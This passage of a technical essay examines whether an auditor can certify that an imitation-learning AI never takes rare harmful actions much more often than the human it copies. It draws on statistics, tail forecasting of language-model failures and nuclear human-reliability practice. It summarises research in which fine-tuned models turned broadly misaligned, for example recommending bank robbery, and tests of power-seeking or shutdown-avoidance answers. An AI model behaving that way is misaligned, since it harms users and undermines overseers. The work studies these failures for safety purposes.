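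The condition rules out Ben, who never takes one of the actions that Ann takes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A finite L implies that the human has a nonzero probability of taking each action within a finite distance of a common one. If the company-wide email were a disaster, the auditor would be assuming that the clerk causes it at least once in 4,000 actions. This assumption makes the ratio small, but the safety argument also requires the human's own probability of disaster to be small.

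### Why the record cannot confirm L

The record can show that L is too small. If the clerk takes two common actions at distance 1 from each other, one with probability 10% and the other with probability 0.1%, then L is at least ln 100, or 4.6. But L must also cover pairs that include unseen actions, and the record has no information about those. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point about functions known only through samples. Samples give a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant, but no upper bound unless someone has sampled every point. The paper suggests using the lower bound as an estimate, since it approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, but the record will contain few or no samples of an action that the human almost never takes.

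Statisticians have studied a similar problem with density curves, which describe how probability is spread over a continuous range. A *confidence band* is a pair of curves meant to enclose the true density. It is *honest* if, from some known sample size onward, its stated confidence holds for every density under consideration. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) discusses a theorem of Low's about bands that must be honest for both smooth and rough densities. Even when the true density is smooth, such a band cannot narrow as fast as one designed only for smooth densities. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) describes the equivalent result for a single point, where an honest interval must on average be as wide as the roughest permitted density requires.

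An estimate of the curve can still improve at the faster rate when the curve's smoothness is unknown, but the statistician can't tell how accurate the estimate has become. Hoffmann and Nickl also show that, for each fixed density, a narrower band is eventually valid. The sample size this takes depends on the unknown density, so an auditor with a fixed number of demonstrations cannot use this guarantee.

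One remedy is to assume *self-similarity*, meaning that the curve is about as rough at scales too small to observe as at the larger scales the data cover. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) shows that this assumption makes honest bands possible over a continuous range of smoothness levels, and that a slightly weaker version is not enough. Curves that violate self-similarity have probability zero under a natural way of drawing smooth functions at random.

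For a clerk, the equivalent assumption would be that log probabilities vary among rare actions about as much as they do among common ones. This seems doubtful, because people follow rules. A clerk may switch easily between several ways of filing a document and still regard deleting the archive as forbidden. Sharp boundaries like this are common in human behaviour, though unusual among randomly drawn functions. The auditor's task is also harder because these theorems concern the absolute error of a density, while a ratio bound depends on the relative error where the density is near zero.

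### Choosing the distance

The result also depends on how the auditor measures distance. The commands "delete the old archive" and "delete the only archive" differ by one word, but a clerk might issue the first every week and never issue the second. If distance counts changed words, the two commands are close together and the assumption is false unless L is very large. A distance based on consequences puts them far apart, which makes the lower limit very small. Whoever defines such a distance must already know which actions are harmful, as with classes chosen for pooling.

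L has to be large when distance is the number of changed words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word message has about a million variants that differ in one word. If the clerk sends the original message 10% of the time, the variants share at most the remaining 90%, so at least one has a probability of 9 in 10 million or less. The original is at least about 110,000 times as likely as that variant, so L is at least 11.6 per word. For a variant with two changed words, the lower limit on its probability is then at best about one in 120 billion.

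Probabilities can also change abruptly from one situation to a similar one, at least in language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no attempt to trick the models under test. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the chat model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for this request but 0.15% for a version that asked about ways to "belittle" someone.

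If such a rewording counts as distance 1, L must be at least 19.5. This version was the most harmful of the 25, and an estimated probability of a few in a trillion is unlikely to be precise. Phi-4 is also trained to refuse such requests, so people may well react less to wording than it does. An auditor who assumes a small L would need evidence that people react less.

The auditor can at least estimate the probability that a new human action will be farther than a distance r from every demonstration. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to do this, using the share of demonstrations that are farther than r from all the others. If 50 of 10,000 demonstrations are that isolated, the estimate is 0.5%. Like the original Good–Turing estimate, it gives no lower limit on the probability of a single action.

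### Assuming that safety varies smoothly

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) assumes that a car's clearance, rather than a probability, varies smoothly with its actions. The imitator learns from human drivers, and a safety filter restricts its actions. For a sample of possible accelerations and steering movements, the filter checks whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking or swerving, whatever the vehicles around it did within their physical limits. Smoothness lets the filter extend each result to similar actions. If a checked action leaves a clearance of 4 metres, and clearance changes by at most 2 metres per unit of action, then every action within 2 units is safe. When the imitator proposes an action outside the safe set, the filter moves it to a nearby safe one.

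On recorded motorway traffic, this imitator never crashed or left the road, while comparable imitators without the filter did so in 11% to 22% of drives. Its paths were somewhat less like the human driver's. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the imitator.

The smoothness constant here comes from the physics of vehicles, so the designers can calculate it without data on rare human behaviour. The guarantee does not depend on the human's probability of an action. But the method works only for harms the designers can define and measure, such as collisions.

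### When the missing mass becomes learnable

The other kind of assumption concerns the overall pattern of probabilities, from the most common action to the rarest. No estimator can learn the missing mass in relative error for every human policy, but some patterns make it learnable. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, found a sufficient condition, which Mossel and Ohannessian restate in a simple form. The expected number of actions that appear exactly once,

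K = Σ N · h(a) · (1 − h(a))^(N−1),

must grow without limit as N grows. The relative error of the Good–Turing estimate then shrinks toward zero.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of actions observed exactly once, divided by the sample size N. If that number averages K, it typically varies by about √K through chance, so the estimate's relative error is around 1/√K, which is 10% when K is 100 and 1% when K is 10,000. The estimate also exceeds the missing mass by up to 1/N on average, which is about 1/K of the estimate and also vanishes as K grows.

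K grows without limit if the policy has a *heavy tail*, meaning that probabilities fall slowly from common actions to rare ones. In a power law, the j-th most common action has probability proportional to j^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1. K then grows in proportion to N^α, so the relative error shrinks in proportion to N^(−α/2). Ayed and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate for every power law. If α = 1/2, collecting 100 times as many demonstrations reduces the error by a factor of only about 3.

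With the geometric probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, K stays near 1.4 however long the record is. Each time N doubles, one more action becomes likely enough that it might appear once, but another becomes common enough to appear repeatedly. In about a fifth of records no action appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero even though the true value is not.

Mossel and Ohannessian note that language often has a heavy tail, which helps explain why methods like Good–Turing are useful for predicting word sequences. Other human behaviour might have one too. But an auditor who knows only that the tail is heavy cannot work out how many demonstrations are enough, because the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly for some heavy-tailed policies. Even with an accurate estimate of the unseen actions' total probability, the auditor would not know how the human divides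 it among them.

A stronger assumption can answer that question. Mossel and Ohannessian consider the family of all geometric distributions, in which the j-th action has probability

h(j) = (1 − α) · α^(j−1)

for some unknown α between 0 and 1. Here α is the ratio between one action's probability and the one before it. Their method numbers the actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, takes the average number in the record, and estimates α as 1 minus one over that average. It then puts this α into the formula and adds up the probabilities of all unseen actions. They prove that this learns the missing mass in relative error, although Good–Turing fails for the same policies.

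The method works because the auditor can estimate α from common actions and use it to calculate the probabilities of rare ones. If the true α is 1/2 and there are a million demonstrations, the estimate of α will typically be off by about 0.07%. The relative error in an action's probability grows with each step down the list, but it is still only about 1.4% at around the 20th action, where the unseen actions begin. Even for the 40th action, which has a probability of about one in a trillion, the typical error is about 3%. Fitting a policy with many parameters also uses data on common actions to estimate the probabilities of rare ones, if the policy is built on features that both share.

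This precision depends on knowing in advance which action is the 40th and on the formula holding that far down the list. A clerk might follow the formula for the first 39 actions but never take the 40th. The auditor would almost certainly see no difference in a million demonstrations and would still report a probability of one in a trillion. If an imitator sometimes took the action, the ratio of its probability to the clerk's would be infinite.

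### Extending a tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory offers a less rigid way to extrapolate. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent measurements approaches one of three families as the number of measurements grows. One of them is the *Gumbel* family. In the simplest case, the share of measurements above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so a plot of the logarithm of that share against the threshold is a straight line. One can fit the line to the highest observations and extend it to levels nobody has observed.

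Suppose 1% of a clerk's transfers exceed $10,000 and 0.1% exceed $20,000. If the share keeps falling tenfold with every additional $10,000, 0.01% exceed $30,000 and one in a million exceeds $50,000. An auditor could use the one-in-a-million figure as a lower limit on the clerk's probability of making a transfer above $50,000. But if the clerk has no authority to transfer more than $40,000, the true probability may be zero, and a record with nothing near $40,000 would not reveal the restriction. Extreme value theory allows for tails with an upper end, but the auditor still has to judge from the observed transfers which kind of tail continues beyond them.

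### Forecasting a language model's rare failures

Researchers now use the same idea to predict how AI models will behave in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, from tests on only a few hundred requests, how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and generated 100,000 requests for each. For each request they computed p, the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

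Their *Gumbel-tail method* converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. It takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach each score.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has a score of at least −2.0 (p = 0.06%), and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1.5 (p = 1.1%). Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then raises the highest score by about 0.5. For 100,000 requests, the line predicts a highest score of about −0.5 (p = 19%). The method could therefore predict that a harmful answer is likely in deployment even if a thousand test requests produced none.

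Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For forecasts to 10,000 requests, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 requests reduced the average error from about 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

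The method did better in some other tests. One test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under many system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. All the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assumed that test and deployment requests came from the same source.

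*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts fail. The straight line must hold over the whole range of the forecast. If the true tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast tends to be too low, and if it is lighter, too high. The test set must also contain the kinds of request that produce the highest scores in deployment. In one of the paper's experiments, a particularly effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts would miss it about 87% of the time, and the fitted line would then describe only the other prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts would include it about 94% of the time.

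They found the same problem with real conversations. Using prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

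Since no forecaster can predict rare scores that are unrelated to common ones, Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead of the forecaster. They trained each model so that a line fitted to a small test set would predict the model's worst results on a larger one. In the experiment with the rare attack, this reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the most dangerous prompts much less dangerous.

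### Why these methods do not apply to the human

The forecasts extrapolate the imitator's side of the ratio, where p is available for every request. Even if a model refuses all 1,000 test requests, its probability of complying varies between requests, and the method fits its line to that variation. A person's record contains only what they did in each situation. If no demonstration includes the harmful action, the auditor has a list of refusals and no probabilities to fit a line to. Measuring p for a person in one situation would require putting them in it thousands of times, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

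Other methods for rare events depend on the same access. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, then sample answers from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes related ways of generating and studying outputs too rare to appear in ordinary tests. These methods can't be used on a human clerk, because we can't make an unsafe copy of a person, and retraining people to make their rare behaviour predictable would change the policy that the imitator is supposed to match.

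The safer direction of error is also reversed. When developers forecast a model's failures, an overestimate makes them more cautious. But if the auditor overestimates the human's probability of a disaster, the ratio looks smaller than it is and a dangerous imitator may pass. About two-thirds of the Gumbel-tail forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. If estimates of human behaviour tended to err the same way, they would usually favour the imitator.

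Forecasting the imitator's probability of a harmful behaviour is still useful when the auditor can name the behaviour. A single act can take an enormous number of forms, and adding up the imitator's probabilities for all of them may be impractical, so the auditor needs an estimate of the total. The auditor would have no score to forecast for behaviour that nobody has thought to name.

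## Assuming that rare and common behaviour share the same features

Forecasts of a model's rare failures start from a list of probabilities, but a record of human behaviour contains only choices. An auditor can still use those choices to learn about rare actions if rare and common actions share *features*, such as deleting something, handling the company archive or acting without approval.

### A policy with linear scores

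A *softmax-linear policy* gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let φ(a) be a list of d known numbers that describe action a in the current situation, and let w be a list of d weights, which stay the same in every situation. The score w·φ(a) is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The human's probability of the action is

h(a) = e^(w·φ(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(w·φ(b)) over every available action b. The log probability is therefore the score minus ln Z, and ln Z is the same for all actions in a situation.

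*Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes that demonstrators behave this way when there are too many situations to treat each one separately. It rejects a model in which the demonstrator always picks the highest-scoring action, because a small error in the weights could then produce a completely different policy. Chen and colleagues use the same formula as a simplified language model. A real language model also computes its next-token scores as weighted combinations of features, but it learns the features as well as the weights.

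### Why the bound covers unseen actions

Suppose the imitator follows the same formula with slightly different weights. Let Δ be the vector of differences between its weights and the human's, and let ‖Δ‖ be its length. Suppose φ(a) has length at most B for every action a.

The imitator's score for an action then differs from the human's by at most B‖Δ‖. Each term in Z changes by a factor of at most e^(B‖Δ‖), so ln Z also changes by at most B‖Δ‖. Adding the two changes gives

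|ln[m(a)/h(a)]| ≤ 2B‖Δ‖ for every action a.

This is a ratio bound with C = e^(2B‖Δ‖). The human's probability does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for an action the human takes one time in ten and one the human takes one time in a trillion. The formula also rules out Ben, because it gives every action a positive probability.

The size of ‖Δ‖ depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about each weight. The *feature information matrix* records how much the features of the human's choices vary within a situation, averaged over situations. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of the combination of features that varies least. By the standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood,

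‖Δ‖ is at most of the order of √(d/(Nλ)).

With 100 weights, λ = 0.1 and a million demonstrations, ‖Δ‖ is about 0.03. If B = 5, the log ratio is at most about 0.32, so C is about 1.4. An auditor who only counted occurrences would need 15.7 billion demonstrations to certify even a ratio of 1.8 for a one-in-a-billion action.

The result is weaker for long episodes because the ratios for each step multiply. Over 100 steps, the same calculation limits the ratio to about e^32, or tens of trillions. Only an episode in which every action has the worst possible features would reach that limit, and KL(human‖imitator) for the whole episode is about 0.005 nats. Lowering the limit on the 100-step ratio to 10 would take about 190 million recorded actions.

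Smoothing an imitator's action probabilities is a routine precaution, but it can also break the bound. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* mixes a little uniform randomness into its imitator to keep KL(human‖imitator) finite. Like adding one to every count, this can make the rarest actions far too probable, no matter how accurate the weights are.

### Rare acts with common ingredients

Suppose each of a clerk's commands combines an operation, a target and a setting, every combination is available, and a command's score is the sum of its parts' scores. The probability of a command is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. If the clerk chooses "delete", "company archive" and "no backup" in one of every 1,000 commands each, the clerk deletes the archive without a backup once in a billion commands.

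A million demonstrations would almost certainly not include that command, but they would include each of its parts about 1,000 times. The auditor could estimate each part's probability to within about 3%, and the probability of the whole command to within about 5%.

The assumption is that rare acts consist of features that are common in the data, and that these features combine according to the formula. Firm rules violate the second condition, just as they violate smoothness. To represent a clerk's rule against deleting the archive without a backup, the policy needs an extra feature that equals 1 for the forbidden command and 0 for everything else.

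Suppose an action has probability p and is the only action with a certain feature. That feature has a variance of about p, so λ is at most about p. The typical error in the feature's weight is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of times the action appears.

| Expected sightings | Typical error in the weight | Resulting error in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | a factor of 1.4 |
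| 1 | 1 | a factor of 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | a factor of 22,000 |

With ten sightings, the auditor does about as well as by counting. The last row is included only for completeness, because the large-sample theory fails long before that point. In that case the record would probably not contain the action, and the auditor would again face the problem of Ann and Ben.

Leaving out the extra feature does not help. The auditor can still compute λ from the known features and the fitted weights, and may get a large λ and a C of 1.4. If the clerk does follow the rule, that certificate is false. A large λ shows that the data determine the weights of the listed features, but the list may still be incomplete.

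The same problem arises if the human's true scores only approximately follow the formula. A misfit of at most ε on every action would add at most 2ε to the log ratio, but training and testing limit only the average misfit. Suppose the formula gives an action a probability of one in a billion, and the human's true score for it is 20 lower than the formula's. The imitator takes the action about 485 million times as often as the human, yet this adds about 0.00000002 nats to KL(imitator‖human).

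Training can also distort the tail even when the data follow such a formula. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a small language model trained on artificial text whose next-token probabilities came from linear scores. Adam and two related training methods gave rare tokens less probability than their actual frequency at one setting, but the bias was too small to measure at another. Underestimating a token does not violate the ratio bound for that token, but the misfit depended on a training setting, not on the source of the text.

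### Learning the features from many demonstrators

In practice the learner has to find the features itself. *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that does this by imitating many experts at different tasks. The learner fits one shared *representation* (a function that turns each situation into a list of features) and separate weights for each expert. For a new task, it keeps the representation and learns only new weights.

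Their main theorem limits the imitator's extra cost on a new task. With a shared representation, the number of demonstrations a new task needs is proportional to the number of actions, K. Learning from scratch needs a number proportional to the larger of K and the logarithm of the number of candidate representations. If that logarithm is 1,000 and there are ten actions, sharing reduces the requirement about a hundredfold. Arora and colleagues call such comparisons qualitative because they compare upper limits. In their experiment with a simulated swimmer, learning from only two or four experts sometimes ended up worse than learning from scratch, because the shared representation was poor and more data on the new task could not correct it.

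The theorem gives little information about tails because it bounds average cost and assumes that each expert always takes the same action in a given situation. A softmax imitator gives all other actions some probability. The expert gives them zero probability, so the ratio of the imitator's probability to the expert's is infinite for those actions.

It also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, instead require the old tasks to be diverse, as measured by a constant σ. One part of their error limit is proportional to 1/σ and shrinks with the square root of the amount of old data, so if σ is halved, keeping that part the same takes four times as much old data. As with λ, the guarantee is lost as σ approaches zero, but unlike λ, σ can't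 practically be measured before training, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) similarly finds that, in simple control systems, sharing reduces the imitator's tracking error if the demonstrations are diverse enough and have a common low-dimensional representation.

Pooling demonstrations from many people can make a rare feature common in the data. A clerk may almost never delete an archive, while a records manager does so every week. From their combined records, the learner could learn to recognize archive deletion as a feature, but not how much weight the clerk gives it. This is why the error bound of Chan and colleagues has a separate term that shrinks only with demonstrations of the new task, which here is imitating the clerk. The problem is smaller if the imitator copies the whole office, because archive deletion is common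 across the group.

### Low-dimensional structure in language models

A language model's next-token scores are linear by design. The network summarizes the preceding text as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, and each token's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with fixed weights for that token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) tests whether longer responses have a similar structure. It uses tables of the model's log probabilities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation. Such a table has low *rank* if every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows.

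For a wide range of models, a low-rank table came close to the real one, and the fit hardly changed as the tables grew to up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. An untrained model lacked this structure. Golowich and colleagues could also approximate a model's response to one prompt by combining its outputs for unrelated, nonsensical prompts. This is good evidence that a model's behaviour in one context depends on the same few quantities as its behaviour in others.

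The low-rank fit is weaker evidence for a ratio bound. The first paper measured the fit by average KL divergence, mostly on the 50 likeliest tokens, although a random choice of tokens gave similar results. In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) averaged the error in log probability over all tokens, so that rare tokens counted as much as common ones. The error fell so slowly as the rank grew that halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. They consider an average error more faithful to real models than a limit on the worst error, but a ratio bound requires a limit on the worst error.

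The second paper also proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model with this structure if the error falls much faster with rank than it did in the experiment. The algorithm needs the model's log probabilities in contexts it chooses, which a person could not provide. Computer scientists widely believe that some models, even of rank two, cannot be learned efficiently from samples alone.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) examines the training text itself, which is closer to the human side of the ratio. For about 84,000 contexts, Izzo counted how often each token came next, then fitted these frequencies with linear scores of rank 2,560. The fit was much closer than that of even the largest trained model in the study, which had 12 billion parameters, so the text seems to allow a low-dimensional description. But the fit gave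 each context 2,560 adjustable numbers, and Izzo leaves open whether the structure would hold with more contexts. The study also measured closeness by total variation, which is insensitive to rare tokens. For tokens that never followed a context, the scores were fitted to a frequency of zero, whatever the tokens' true probability.

### Distant behaviours that change together

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* give more direct evidence that very different behaviours share parameters. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear with secure code, or with insecure code framed as educational.

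Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice had no such effect. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found ten directions that strongly controlled the behaviour. They named one of these the "toxic persona". Pushing the original model's activity along it made the model misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model's activity the other way suppressed the bad answers. Training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

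Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that four open models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated test questions after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Models trained on good advice in the same fields did so at most 0.4% of the time. Strengthening a single internal feature in one of these well-behaved models raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

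Later work complicates this account. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice could undo the misalignment, and that the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared once the lengths matched.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 training sets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though Qwen's score may be low because the training method reached too little of its network. Two trained models with identical scores on a standard misalignment test usually still differed by more than 0.2 on at least one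 kind of behaviour. Researchers still disagree about what causes the broad effect.

Shared parameters can help a guarantee because they let ordinary demonstrations influence behaviour that never appears in the record, as the 200 harmless examples did. They are also dangerous, because an error in a shared weight affects every action that uses it. If a thousand harmful actions share a feature and the imitator's weight for that feature is too high by 2, all thousand can become about seven times too likely, even if the record contains none of them.

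A more serious difficulty is that the experiments show which behaviours go together in language models, and the same behaviours may not go together in people. A clerk who writes insecure code out of ignorance is no more likely than anyone else to recommend robbing a bank. If an imitator's features link the two, copying the clerk's code could make it recommend crimes that the clerk never would. The human policy would then lie outside the family of policies that the imitator can represent, and the limit of 2B‖Δ‖ would not apply.

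Some evidence suggests that human data are less prone to this. Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model became slightly incoherent. However, these tests can detect only large effects. Vetter and colleagues' standard test has 240 answers, so by the rule of three, a model that gives no misaligned answers on it could still have a misalignment rate of about 1%.

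## Assuming a prior over human policies

An auditor can also assume a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible human policy before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the record to give a *posterior*, the updated probability of each policy. A prior can give a policy little weight without ruling it out. But for an action absent from the record, the lower limit on the probability that the human takes it depends heavily on the auditor's choice of prior.

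### One record and two priors

Suppose a million demonstrations contain no deletion of the archive, and the clerk deletes it with unknown probability p. A common prior for p is the *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

After k deletions in N demonstrations, the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + N − k. The prior's α therefore acts like a count of deletions the auditor has already seen.

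With α = β = 1, every value of p is equally probable at the start. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the average of p is about 1%, but half of the probability lies below 10⁻³⁰. This second prior might suit an auditor who thinks that most clerks practically never delete archives and a few do so often. The same million demonstrations then give these results:

| Prior | 5% lower limit on p | 95% upper limit on p |
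|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | about 10⁻¹³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The two ranges do not overlap. If the imitator deletes the archive once in a million actions, the uniform prior lets the auditor conclude with 95% probability that the ratio is at most about 20. The other prior gives a limit of about 10¹³⁰. The uniform prior's limit is the same one the auditor could certify after seeing one real deletion, because this prior adds one imaginary deletion to the record.

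Neither prior allows for a clerk like Ben, who never takes the action. Suppose the auditor gives that possibility a 1% chance and spreads the other 99% uniformly over p. A clerk who never deletes always produces a clean record, whereas under the uniform prior a clean record of a million actions has only a one in a million chance. Given such a record, the posterior probability that the clerk never deletes is therefore 99.99%, so the lower limit on p is zero and the auditor loses the certificate.

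The meaning of "uniform" also depends on how the auditor describes the actions. A uniform prior over all lists of probabilities for K actions gives each unseen action a lower limit of about 0.05/(N + K). For the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, this limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

A 95% posterior probability is also a weaker guarantee than a distribution-free certificate. It describes an average over clerks drawn from the prior, while the certificate must be reliable for every clerk. If the clerk is Ben, an auditor with the uniform prior will wrongly approve this imitator every time.

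### Minimum error rates in nuclear safety

Records of other people could supply a prior for actions that some of them take often enough to be counted. For rarer actions, the prior has to come from judgement, which nuclear safety analysts also use when they estimate the chance that a power plant's operators will make a serious mistake. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from an electricity industry research institute, explains that operating records can show how often equipment fails, but that collecting such data on the relevant human errors is not feasible. Analysts instead use models based on expert judgement and limited data, some of it from simulators. These models sometimes give extremely low probabilities, which many analysts replace with a minimum value.

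In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) (NUREG-1792)*, Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggest that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be below about 10⁻⁵ without a justification, because analysts can rarely rule out causes their models omit, such as an operator's heart attack. The report gives 0.1 to 0.0001 as the expected range for most probabilities of single errors made after an accident has begun.

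The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) also recommends a minimum probability of 10⁻⁵ for a single error. At around 10⁻⁶, causes that analysts would normally ignore could make up much of the total error probability. Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee success either, since operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes. The handbook does allow 10⁻⁶ for well-practised responses if operators also have ample time, many signals that they need to act, procedures that help them correct mistakes, and no distractions.

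EPRI concluded that none of the existing approaches to setting these numbers rested on objective evidence. Of the six utilities that answered its survey, three set no minimum probability for a single error, and the others used minimums from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. EPRI proposed values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, set partly by comparison with equipment failure rates so that human errors would not artificially dominate the results.

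The minimum is still needed when the analysis is more detailed. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding specific causes that could make several operator actions fail together. The method still adds an event with a minimum probability to cover whatever the analysts have missed.

Setting the minimum too high is usually the cautious mistake for a reactor, as it is when forecasting a model's failures, but it makes an imitator easier to approve. Suppose the auditor assumes that the clerk deletes the archive at least once in 100,000 actions. An imitator that deletes it once in 10,000 would then pass with C = 10, even if the clerk never does. The chance of a heart attack is also a reason to expect that people will sometimes fail to act, but not that a clerk will type the command that deletes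 an archive.

Minimum probabilities also add up. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, give the example of two combinations of errors that each receive the minimum of 10⁻⁵. If the same heart attack would cause both, the model counts its risk twice. A minimum of 10⁻⁵ is impossible for more than 100,000 mutually exclusive actions, because their probabilities would sum to more than 1.

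### What a Bayesian mixture guarantees

A prior over whole policies can also produce an imitator. The designer lists candidate policies and gives each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1. After each demonstration, the learner multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the recorded action, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions:

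m(a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(a),

where ν(a) is a candidate's probability for action a and w(ν) is its current weight.

If the true human policy h is a candidate with weight w, this sum includes the term w · h(a), and no other term is negative. Therefore

m(E) ≥ w · h(E) for every event E.

The mixture can underweight human behaviour by at most a factor of 1/w, where w is the weight on the human policy. If w is the prior weight, the same bound holds for whole histories, so KL(human‖mixture) is at most ln(1/w) in total, however many actions the history contains. A prior weight of one in a billion limits the total to 20.7 nats, which over a million actions is an average of at most about 0.00002 nats per action.

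No similar bound limits how much the mixture can overweight an event. Its probability for E is w · h(E) plus the other candidates' contributions. Suppose the true policy has 99.9% of the weight, and the other candidates all delete the archive as soon as they have access to it. The mixture will then delete the archive at the first opportunity with probability one in 1,000, even if the human never would. If no demonstration includes a clerk with that access, more demonstrations of the same kind will not reduce these candidates' weight relative to the true policy's.

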